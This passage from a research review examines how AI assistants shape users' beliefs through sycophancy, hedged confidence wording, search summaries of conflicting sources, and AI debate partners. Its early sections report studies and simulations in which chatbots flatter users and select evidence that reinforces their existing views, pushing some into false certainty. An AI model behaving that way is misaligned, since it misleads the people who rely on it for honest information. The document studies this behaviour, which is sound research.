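A second difference is how much the assistant knows that the user doesn't. In the jar example, suppose the assistant draws some beads from the real jar and the rest from the kind of jar the user named. If the user's guess is false and she treats every bead as if it came from the real jar, she will still move towards the truth on average, as long as more than half the beads did come from it. An assistant can therefore be quite biased and still be worth consulting.

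In the 30 decisions, the assistant could explain a tax schedule or work out a probability, and 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning, so users received a fair amount of real evidence. In the number puzzle, the default assistant apparently supplied few sequences that could have exposed a narrow guess. In a quarrel, the assistant may have no independent evidence to offer, because all its information about the other person comes from the user. This would explain why the largest effects appeared in quarrels, but so could the lack of a neutral group.

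Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users expect flattery and allow for it. If a user knows that her assistant tends to agree with her, she can discount its support and take its objections more seriously. On this account, only unexpected sycophancy does harm, which would explain why the more sycophantic version weakened the benefit. They point out that choices converged more among people who use AI at least weekly (p = 0.02), who ought to know best how it behaves. But frequent users may just be better at getting useful information from an assistant.

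Other evidence casts doubt on whether people reliably discount sycophancy. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) could recognise it when asked, rating highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones (d = 2.32). But participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments thought that chatbots which agreed with them were unbiased, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called theirs "objective" or "honest". People who believe they are right have no obvious reason to see agreement as flattery.

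Even users who perfectly discount a chatbot's agreement can become certain of something false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated rational users who talked to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the user stated an opinion, and the chatbot replied either impartially or with whatever would most strengthen that opinion, whether true or not. Users very rarely became at least 99% sure of something false with an impartial chatbot, but they did so in half of all conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

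They then tried two remedies. One limited the chatbot to true statements, though it could still choose which ones to mention. The other gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but she still had to infer how sycophantic this one was. Each remedy made false certainty less common, but even both together did not eliminate it. Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to a judge who knows that the prosecutor selects the evidence. The judge can allow for this, but still has to reach a verdict without seeing what the prosecutor left out.

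These are simulations, and real people can close the chat and ask somebody else. But the simulations show how an assistant could help most users and badly mislead a few. The danger in the model is a feedback loop in which an early reply nudges the user's opinion, she states the new opinion, and the next reply supports it. Most conversations with a mildly sycophantic chatbot escape this loop because enough impartial evidence gets through, but some do not. A three-minute chat about a single decision gives the loop little time to develop, and if it caught only a handful of 1,500 people, the average would barely change.

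## How the assistant's wording of confidence changes the user's confidence

Sycophancy affects which evidence users hear. Users also judge how strong that evidence is, partly by how sure the assistant sounds. Suppose the woman who drinks wine asks whether a daily glass protects the heart, and the assistant replies, "I'm not sure, but it probably doesn't." She could conclude that this assistant is unreliable on medical matters and look for a better one, or that the question is open and a cardiologist couldn't settle it either.

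Only the second conclusion makes her more tolerant of uncertainty. The first may make her less tolerant, since she is now looking for someone who sounds sure. Experiments on hedging (wording that signals doubt) have mostly measured the first.

### From a probability to a word to a reader

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these to estimate its confidence. But the probability of a particular wording is not the probability that the answer is true, because a model may divide its probability between two phrasings of the same answer. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore put the same question to a model many times and checked how many of the extra answers contradicted the first:

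confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all extra answers)

If 5 of 20 extra answers contradict the sentence, the confidence score is 75%. This score measures consistency, which is weak evidence of whether a question is open. A model would score 100% if it always replied "the studies disagree" or always replied "wine protects the heart."

A model then has to put its confidence into words, and Liu and Cohan tested whether 13 models did this consistently on 11 sets of questions. Each model could use words in its own way, so "perhaps" could mean 90% as long as it always meant 90%. The models were often inconsistent. The usual meaning of a hedge from OpenAI's GPT-5 differed from the model's actual confidence by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions of the same kind, and by 26 points on different kinds of question.

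Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So a user can infer something from whether an assistant hedges, but not much from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 80 models, is more favourable to hedges. It found them better calibrated than either word probabilities or the confidence percentages that models state. This is compatible with Liu and Cohan's result, because they compared hedges with the model's own consistency, while this study compared them with whether the answers were right.

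Finally, the user has to interpret the word. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; later published in *npj Complexity*) compared the percentages that people and models attach to such words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some words but not others, and their estimates changed when the prompt described a man or a woman, or gave the scenario in Chinese. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) explains that the models agree with people about extremes like "impossible" but differ on words like "maybe". It illustrates the problem with a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% and a reader who takes it to mean 65%, though these figures are not measured averages.

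Newer models come closer to people's understanding of probability words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but tended to give higher probabilities for all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". If models also use the expressions this way when they write, users will read most hedges as less probable than the model meant. For example, they will be too doubtful about a treatment that is "likely" to work and too relaxed about an "unlikely" side effect.

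"Possible" is a poor word for an open question because people disagree about what it means. The models interpret it as a probability of about 51%. People's estimates average about 37%, but some people take it to mean almost zero and others about fifty-fifty. If an assistant says that a benefit to the heart is possible, some users will think nobody knows and others will think it's very doubtful.

Percentages avoid this ambiguity, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people find them hard to interpret and act on. A bare "50%" also doesn't show how much evidence there is.

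### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main early test of how people respond to hedges, a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one like "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw the AI's answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI.

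| | No hedges | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects, and none were significant in these comparisons. People who saw first-person hedges were also less keen to use the system again.

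However, the researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Hedging helped because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any loss of trust useful. An exploratory analysis gives a rough idea of when it would stop helping. A first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right with probability q, random hedging therefore helps only when

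8.4 × (1 − q) > 3.0 × q

which means when q is below about 74%. For the impersonal hedge, the corresponding changes were 11.7 and 15.2 points, and the limit is about 57%. These estimates are imprecise, and people might respond differently to a better system, but an assistant that is usually right could easily make its users less accurate by hedging indiscriminately.

These outcomes all concern trust in the assistant. Every question had a known answer, so anyone who decided a question was open was mistaken. People in the first-person group sensibly looked elsewhere more often after a hedge, and reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their confidence in their own final answers was only slightly lower after a hedge (4.26 versus 4.42 out of 5).

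Kim and colleagues did collect some evidence on the other effect by asking people why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 said the AI couldn't answer the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting or unreliable information. Only ten said the question was inherently difficult.

The wording made some difference to how users explained the AI's uncertainty. In the group that saw first-person wording ("I'm not sure"), 20.7% blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the group that saw impersonal wording ("It's not clear"), a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), though that gap could be due to chance. "It's not clear" may therefore be better for teaching users that a question is open, even though "I'm not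 sure" did more to stop them copying wrong answers.

Later work has not shown that hedging reliably improves judgment. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered users' confidence and their acceptance of the AI's answers but did not make users more accurate. In another study the paper reviews, people were more willing to follow an AI's recommendation when the AI showed high confidence, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

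Hedges may encourage users to check sources. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people opened the cited source for 70% of answers that included "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. The pilot had only six participants, so this is very weak evidence.

### How detail and tone change beliefs

Kim and colleagues recorded people's final answers, which can't show whether someone who kept her answer became less sure of it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured changes in belief in a preregistered experiment with 304 American participants. Each participant rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), before and after reading an AI response to each one.

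The responses came in two levels of detail and three tones. A brief response had one fact and one citation, while a detailed one had at least two of each, plus at least two statistics. The low-confidence tone used hedges such as "I'm not sure", and the high-confidence tone used words like "undoubtedly". The medium tone used neither, so "moderately confident" in this study means a plain statement, which is how the model wrote by default.

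Wu and colleagues defined two measures. Subtract 50 from each rating, so that beliefs run from −50 to 50, and call the belief before the response x₁ and the belief after it x₂. Let a be 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then

belief switch = 1 if x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, otherwise 0

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

Suppose a user rates her confidence that wine protects the heart at 80 out of 100, and the AI disputes the claim. If she drops to 60, she has shifted 20 points but still agrees with the claim. If she drops to 40, she has shifted 40 points and now disagrees with it. An experiment that recorded only whether she agreed would miss the first change.

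Plain statements moved people most, shifting them an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for emphatic statements and 10.6 for hedged ones. Compared with hedged wording, plain wording also roughly doubled the odds of a switch, while emphatic wording had no significant effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence makes an AI less persuasive, but that conclusion is less secure because they compared each tone with the hedged one and report no direct test of plain against emphatic wording.

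Detail mattered about as much as tone. Detailed responses more than doubled the odds of a switch and increased the shift by 3.7 points in the statistical model. Detail and tone did not interact significantly, so combining detail with a plain tone produced the largest changes. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when it was no more accurate.

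People's views shifted more on factual claims (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9), and more when they had started out less sure. The AI was always right on the factual claims, and the share of people on the correct side rose from 63% to 80%. Hedging was a disadvantage there because it made people less responsive to correct answers. On the opinions, the AI argued for a side the researchers had chosen, so a larger shift was not an improvement.

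The experiment measured how far people followed the AI, but it could not detect whether anyone had learned to leave a question open. The researchers wanted participants to take a side, so participants couldn't set the slider to 50. Someone who read a hedged response and correctly concluded that she didn't know the answer still had to choose 49 or 51.

### Users who moved against the AI

In 19.3% of cases, participants moved away from the AI's position, partly because they misunderstood it. After each response, they said which side the AI had taken, and 9.8% of the time they were wrong. They moved against its actual position 75% of the time when they had misread it, compared with 13% when they had understood it. By those figures, misreadings account for about four in ten of the moves against the AI.

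Hedging made people more likely to move against the AI. They did so after 22.7% of hedged responses and about 17.5% of plain and emphatic ones. Wu and colleagues think expressions of uncertainty may lead people to distrust the AI and reject its position. Hedging did not make misreading noticeably more common.

Some of these moves may have been reasonable. Wu and colleagues counted any move away from the AI's side as a deviation, even by a person who agreed with it throughout. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a claim, and the AI supports it but says that the evidence is unclear. If she drops to 70%, she has moved away from the AI's side, but she may have understood its message correctly. To distinguish her from someone who distrusts the AI, a researcher would have to ask why she became less confident.

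### Coloured highlighting in AI search

Colour can show which part of an answer is doubtful. In the second of two experiments in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, using an AI search tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3. One group saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A second group saw these in red and more probable measurements in green, and a control group saw plain text.

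The groups did about equally well on two easy car comparisons. On a third, where the tool's first reply was often wrong, 26% of the control group chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. The highlighting helped mainly by prompting people to search again. It didn't significantly change how reliable they thought the tool was.

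However, the experiment's conditions favoured the highlighting. The researchers had supplied GPT-3 with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task, so red usually marked a real error that a second search could fix. This distrust is useful because it is aimed at one doubtful number rather than the whole tool. But the wine drinker's question, unlike a car's length, is open. If she saw "protects the heart" in red, she might search five more times and find five more answers that disagree.

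### Uncertainty in the world and gaps in the model

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance in the world, and epistemic when it comes from limited knowledge, such as a model's lack of data. Users who understood the difference would have reason to consult a better source when the model lacks data. Chance affects every source, so when it causes the uncertainty, users should keep the AI's estimate if it is the best available and expect the result to vary around it.

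An experiment with 240 people, who predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help, distinguished uncertainty due to the AI's limits from uncertainty due to the costs being unpredictable. Both kinds made people rely less on the AI's predictions than when they saw no uncertainty. At least some people, then, seem to fault the AI even when the outcome itself is unpredictable. The experiment measured trust and reliance, so it can't show whether participants also understood that the costs were hard for anyone to predict.

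Many questions are open because no one has enough evidence yet, rather than because the outcome depends on chance or the assistant has missed the answer. For example, no large trial has yet reported whether 60-year-old drinkers do better to stop or cut down. If the assistant says so, the user learns why it can't answer, whereas "I'm not sure" leaves her to guess. A researcher could test whether she understood by asking if an expert could answer the question today. The test would also need settled questions, so that people who had just learned to say no would not score well.

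### Forecasts made with an AI's help

Forecasting allows a stricter test of users' confidence, because nobody knows the answer when people make their forecasts, and the outcomes later show whether their confidence was justified. It also makes it possible to measure how much misunderstood words reduce accuracy. In Kejriwal's example, a model writes "likely" to mean 80%, but a reader understands 65%. If 80% is right, the reader's expected Brier score is about 0.18, worse than the 0.16 expected for someone who understood the model correctly. Over many such forecasts, she would be consistently underconfident.

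Showing users how uncertain an AI's prediction is can improve their decisions when the uncertainty estimates are sound. In an experiment with 445 people, those who saw a prediction with a picture of its uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw only the prediction or had no AI. The researchers had first calibrated the uncertainty with a scoring rule that, like the Brier rule, rewards honest probabilities. A follow-up with 600 people found no meaningful difference between several ways of drawing the uncertainty. Both experiments measured decision quality, which can improve even if people don't understand why the prediction is uncertain.

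Forecasts could also separate hedging's effect on users' understanding of a question from its effect on their trust in the assistant. Suppose an assistant tells one group that an event has a 60% chance and that nobody can predict it much better. It gives another group the same 60% but adds that it has no data from the past month. The first group should stay close to 60%, while the second should look for recent data and revise their estimate if they find any. If both groups just discounted the forecast, they would have learned to distrust the assistant but nothing about the question.

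## How AI search answers handle sources that disagree

An assistant can express uncertainty well and still mislead users if its sources cover only one side of the evidence. Many assistants now search the web before they reply. The program turns the user's question into a search and passes some of the resulting pages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Disagreement can drop out at any step, because the user may ask about only one side, the search may find only one side, the model may rely mostly on the pages for one side, or the summary may leave the other side out.

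### The user's wording

People tend to choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, usually without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term to find out more. The healthier they thought it was, the more their terms focused on benefits rather than risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had wanted to confirm their belief, and excluding them barely changed the result.

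Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people ended up with beliefs closer to the phrase they had searched, with effect sizes from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The phrases themselves don't seem to have caused this, because when 251 people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ.

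Chatbot answers had a similar effect. People who read ChatGPT's replies to oppositely worded prompts about gas prices, crime or nuclear energy ended up with views about half a standard deviation apart, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) describes research in which conversational search led people to more one-sided information than ordinary search did, particularly when the system reinforced their existing view.

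The effect is smaller when people choose their own words, because most search terms are fairly neutral. Between 9% and 34% of the terms in the first study leaned one way, depending on the topic. In another study, 751 people looked up caffeine and health. Among those who used their own terms, someone who started one point higher on the belief scale ended 0.64 points higher. When everyone searched for both benefits and risks, that difference was only slightly smaller, at 0.55 points. So one-sided wording explains a small part of why people's beliefs survive a search.

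Leung and Urminsky tried to correct the problem by changing what users do. Having people search a second time didn't help, though that study had only 130 participants. Asking people before they searched to imagine how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs worked better. On a seven-point scale, it cut the gap between people who searched for caffeine's benefits and people who searched for its risks from 1.67 points to 0.87.

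They also tried changing the results. In the study closest to everyday use of an assistant, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer then viewed ageing minds more favourably (3.98 against 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

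Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than prompting the user, although no study compared the two directly and the prompt did halve the gap. A prompt helps only if people stop to think before every search, while a broader answer requires no effort from them. It is less clear that the broader answer improved anyone's judgment, because the study measured what people believed afterward, not whether those beliefs were closer to the evidence or whether people understood what researchers disagree about.

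### The pages the model sees and trusts

An assistant could make up for a one-sided question by searching more widely than the user asked. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, used 13 diagnoses that doctors dispute to test whether Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and the AI search engine Perplexity do this. Every answer mentioned the dispute when they searched for the condition's name alone, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did when they asked about its symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists.

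They also asked Google and Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures is safe, and why it is dangerous. On average, 16% of the pages cited in either answer were cited in both on Google, and 31% on Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, the two would share about three on Google and five on Perplexity. Even when both answers cited the same page, they used different parts of it. A patient who checked every citation could therefore find that each sentence was accurate and still not learn that the page also made the opposite case.

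*Answer Bubbles* (2026) ran 11,000 real queries through five search systems and found that the same query could produce different sources, summaries and framing depending on the system.

When a search retrieves pages that disagree, the model has to choose which to rely on. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested this with ConflictingQA, which pairs questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer with real web pages that answer yes or no. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the query and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. This could strengthen the effect of a one-sided query. If the woman who drinks wine asks about "heart benefits of red wine", a wine merchant's page with that title may count for more than a careful review that uses different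 words.

### Grouping and explaining the rival answers

A model may report only one side of a disagreement even when it has been given both. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models texts of about 1,000 words that contained two conflicting answers to a question. Almost every reply mentioned only one of the answers. The models were told to reply with only a name, but when the researchers dropped that instruction in some settings, the models still missed a large majority of the conflicts.

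*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes CONFRAG, a newer test that requires the model to look for disagreement. It has 1,814 questions, with an average of 9.58 web pages for each. On 57.2% of the questions, the pages explicitly contradict each other. One question is whether people with a cold should avoid dairy. Some pages say yes because a protein in milk can increase mucus, and others say no because milk soothes the throat.

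The researchers chose questions likely to divide opinion, so 57.2% is higher than the rate for ordinary searches. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found contradictory evidence for about a quarter of general questions, even unambiguous ones.

For each CONFRAG question, a model received five of the pages and had to group them by answer, state each answer, and list the reasons the pages gave. Five volunteers did the same for 150 of the questions. All scores run from 0 to 1.

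| | Grouping the pages | Stating the answers | Giving the reasons | Put each page in exactly one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 49% |
| Volunteers | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 100% |

The volunteers' scores are low partly because the scoring program looked for particular keywords and missed some correct paraphrases, so the volunteers are a fairer benchmark for the models than a perfect score. GPT-4.1 scored 88% as high as the volunteers for stating the answers, but only 57% as high for giving the reasons.

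Some of the gap in grouping arises because a model got zero for any question where it put a page in two groups or left one out. If the averages include those zeros, as the paper's description suggests, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.61 when it followed the rules, not far below the volunteers' 0.69. Yuan and colleagues still think the main difficulty is reasoning about the conflict. GPT-4.1's score for stating the answers fell from 0.48 on questions with two rival answers to 0.32 on questions with four, so a model that handles a yes-or-no dispute may still omit a third or fourth position.

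The test was easier than real use in one way, because the researchers gave each model the number of groups to find, while a real assistant has to detect that the pages disagree. Still, the volunteers needed 5 to 10 minutes per page, or roughly 25 to 50 minutes for five pages. Few users would spend that long, so even an imperfect grouping could help them.

The models in CONFRAG are also old by now. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues tested some newer ones, though not the strongest, by having them write short reports on 100 of the ConflictingQA topics. They split each report into separate claims and checked every claim against every source. Their main measure is

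conflict score = claims that some sources support and others contradict ÷ all claims

A lower score is better, because a claim that acknowledges both sides shouldn't count as contradicted. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 51%, GPT-5.4 Nano 53% and Qwen3-32B 54%. Telling the models to be cautious and consider all perspectives lowered the scores by at most two percentage points, and more detailed instructions were no more reliable.

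These scores probably make the reports look worse than they were. If a model writes that one study found a benefit and another found none, the measure can count this as two one-sided claims, although a reader would see both sides. The measure also gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a medical journal.

Pointing out specific conflicts to a model seems to work better than a general request for balance. In a separate test, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions from web pages, then told them which of their claims the pages disagreed about and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it had only general instructions to consider the evidence. The other three models gained less. Even after being told about the conflict, one model abandoned its correct answer that Singapore bans importing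 and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

### What readers take from the answer

A one-sided summary can sway readers even when the same page also presents the other side. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 Americans saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words that mentioned only benefits or only harms. The summary contained only information from the results.

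People who read a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary (d = 0.25), and those who read a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower (d = −0.27). The harm summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while the effects of the benefit summaries on those outcomes could be due to chance. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle.

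The benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the subject. Arguing for one side did not make people trust a summary less. However, participants could not click on any of the results, so those who would normally have looked further could not.

The evidence is more reassuring when people actively research a topic. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched two political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about those topics and two others. Research widened the gap between their ratings of true and false statements by about 0.26 units. The chatbot group gained only 0.02 more than the search group, with a plausible range from 0.09 less to 0.13 more. A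 difference as large as half the gain is therefore still possible, but there is no sign that chatbots left people worse informed. Chatbot users also finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

In a second experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no detectable difference to what people learned. This fits earlier evidence that users can gain from an agreeable assistant as long as it gives them real information. But most of these chatbots answered without searching the web, and the statements had known answers. Someone could learn facts and do better on this test but still be far too sure about a question researchers haven't settled.

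Readers can also look at the sources themselves, though *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 10% and 28% of people clicked on an assistant's links in earlier studies. The new study made this easier by putting two short documents in the same window as the AI's verdict on a claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three people never opened any. The share who opened everything was 83% when the AI gave only a verdict and a percentage, but 55% to 57% when it also explained the verdict in words.

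Some explanations described how the documents conflicted and how this affected the AI's certainty. These explanations did not make people better at deciding when to follow the AI, and one participant found some of them "very contradictory and confused". Describing a conflict is apparently not enough if readers can't tell what to conclude from it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated a document as more credible just because it contained numbers.

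### One question answered in three ways

Suppose the woman who drinks wine asks whether a daily glass protects the heart, and the assistant finds five studies. Three conventional studies find less heart disease among people who drink a glass a day, and two genetic studies find no protection. The assistant could answer in any of these ways:

| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes. Most studies find that a daily glass of wine protects the heart. |
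| Flat list | Three studies found less heart disease among people who drink a glass a day. Two studies found no protection. |
| Weighted account | Nobody knows yet, and the case for wine is weaker than three against two. The three favourable studies compared people who chose how much to drink, and light drinkers may also eat better. The two genetic studies should largely avoid that problem, but some researchers doubt their assumptions. A large trial would help. |

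The verdict hides the disagreement. The flat list reports it but doesn't explain it, so the reader will probably go by the count. To see how far the count can mislead, suppose she starts at 50%, and each study's result is twice as likely if its conclusion is true as if it is false. If the five studies are independent, her odds become

2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 2, or 67%

If the three conventional studies share the same flaw, the second and third may add nothing to the first. Her odds are then

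2 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 1/2, or 33%

If the two genetic studies also share a flaw, they too count as one study, and she is back at 50%. The same five studies can therefore support any figure from 33% to 67%, and only the weighted account gives her a reason to choose one.

The weighted account also prepares its reader for the next study. If a fourth conventional study finds a benefit, someone who has read only the flat list and treats the studies as independent will move from 67% to 80%. The reader of the weighted account knows that another study with the same weakness should hardly change her mind, but that a good trial should change it.

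The weighted account is harder to write well, however. The assistant has to judge the quality of the studies, and ConflictingQA suggests that models may rely on the wrong features. In CONFRAG, models did worst at giving the reasons on each side, even though they only had to repeat what the pages said. Working out why two studies reached different results is harder still. A user who can't judge the methods may also be unable to tell a sound weighting from an invented one. When the assistant can't explain the difference, it is better for it to give a flat list and say so than to make up an explanation.

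### When balance misleads

A flat list does the most damage when the question is settled, such as whether heavy drinking is harmful. Koehler's participants were given the exact number of experts on each side, but reading one comment from each side still blurred the difference between consensus and dispute for them. An assistant's list usually leaves out those numbers.

Some remedies for one-sided answers could make settled questions look disputed. Leung and Urminsky instructed the broad chatbot in their study to cover pros and cons, which suits a question with real evidence on both sides but could create false disputes if applied to every question. They warn that broader results may expose some users to more misinformation, and Yuan and colleagues warn that a system that groups viewpoints could simulate a debate where scientists agree.

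Readers may not object to balance, because it makes a system look fair. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that offered four mainstream articles on climate change and four that opposed climate action or called the issue a plot. The 177 participants had either very low or very high belief in conspiracy theories in general. Both groups liked the chatbot, but those with high belief trusted it more (5.5 against 4.4 out of 7) and were keener to use it again. The pattern was the same in a second study of 58 people selected for their views on climate conspiracies.

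Dubey and colleagues had expected believers to trust the chatbot less. They suggest that believers might simply be pleased to see alternative views get more attention. Believers chose about as many mainstream articles as the other group did, but spent less time on three of the four. The study didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, so it shows that people accept this format but not whether they learn from it. In an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026), Dubey acknowledged that the design risks giving misleading views the same weight as scientific consensus.

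Few researchers seem to have measured whether readers understand the disagreement between sources. The main outcomes in these experiments were beliefs, attitudes, factual knowledge, trust, and willingness to follow the AI. The closest exception is *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, which found that AI summaries of social media discussions can change readers' sense of how balanced those discussions were. That finding is about the division of opinion rather than the strength of the evidence.

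An experiment could randomly assign people to read the verdict, the flat list or the weighted account, then ask them how much the studies disagree, why, and what new result should change their minds. Including a settled question, such as whether heavy drinking is harmful, would test whether any of the formats makes settled evidence look disputed.

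## Arguing and deliberating with an AI

A person who reads a search summary, even a fair one, does none of the arguing herself. Teachers have long used debates to get students to argue, often for the side they reject, and classroom experiments have found that this makes opinions less polarised. An AI can now play the opponent for someone with no willing partner, or mediate between members of a group. Researchers have usually measured whether people end up closer in their views or friendlier towards their opponents, but either can happen without anyone judging the evidence better.

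### Arguing for or against one's own view

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested the classroom idea in a preregistered trial with 527 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party and had to argue against the acquaintance's position on an issue such as postal voting. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played the acquaintance. Participants argued for their own view if the acquaintance opposed it, and played devil's advocate if the acquaintance shared it.

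In some conversations the model debated to win, and in others it discussed the topic to find common ground. The model also offered some participants an extra £1 for changing its mind or pointing out its blind spots. Zhu and colleagues divided 469 people among eight versions of the conversation and had the other 58 write an essay alone, for or against their own view. Two weeks later, 350 people came back and did the same task on a new topic.

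Immediately after the first conversation, people who had argued their own side had changed more than the devil's advocates. The gap between how they saw people who agreed with them and people who didn't had narrowed more (d = 0.21), and they had moved further towards the other side (d = 0.20). Zhu and colleagues had expected playing devil's advocate to improve feelings more.

The likely explanation is that the two groups heard different arguments. Someone defending her own side spent about a quarter of an hour hearing GPT-5.1 make the case against her. A devil's advocate spent it hearing GPT-5.1 eloquently defend what she already believed, much as a sycophantic assistant might. The comparison with the essay writers fits this explanation (positive effect sizes favour the AI):

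| AI conversation compared with an essay | Arguing one's own side | Playing devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap in feelings | 0.33 (p = 0.058) | No benefit |
| Opinion closer to the other side | 0.43 | No benefit |
| Empathy during the task | 0.74 | −0.53 |

Empathy here means how well people felt they understood the other side's perspective. People who argued against their own position in an essay felt they understood the other side better than people who did so with an AI, possibly because the essay writers had nobody to rebut them.

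These comparisons are shaky because so few people wrote essays. An even split would put 29 in each essay group, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than 0.4. When Zhu and colleagues pooled all eight AI versions, they found no overall advantage over the essays in feelings or empathy. The pooled empathy result combines two opposite effects, a gain of 0.74 and a loss of 0.53, which average to a gain of about 0.1. The essay writers also worked alone, so the trial can't separate the effect of an AI partner from the effect of having any partner.

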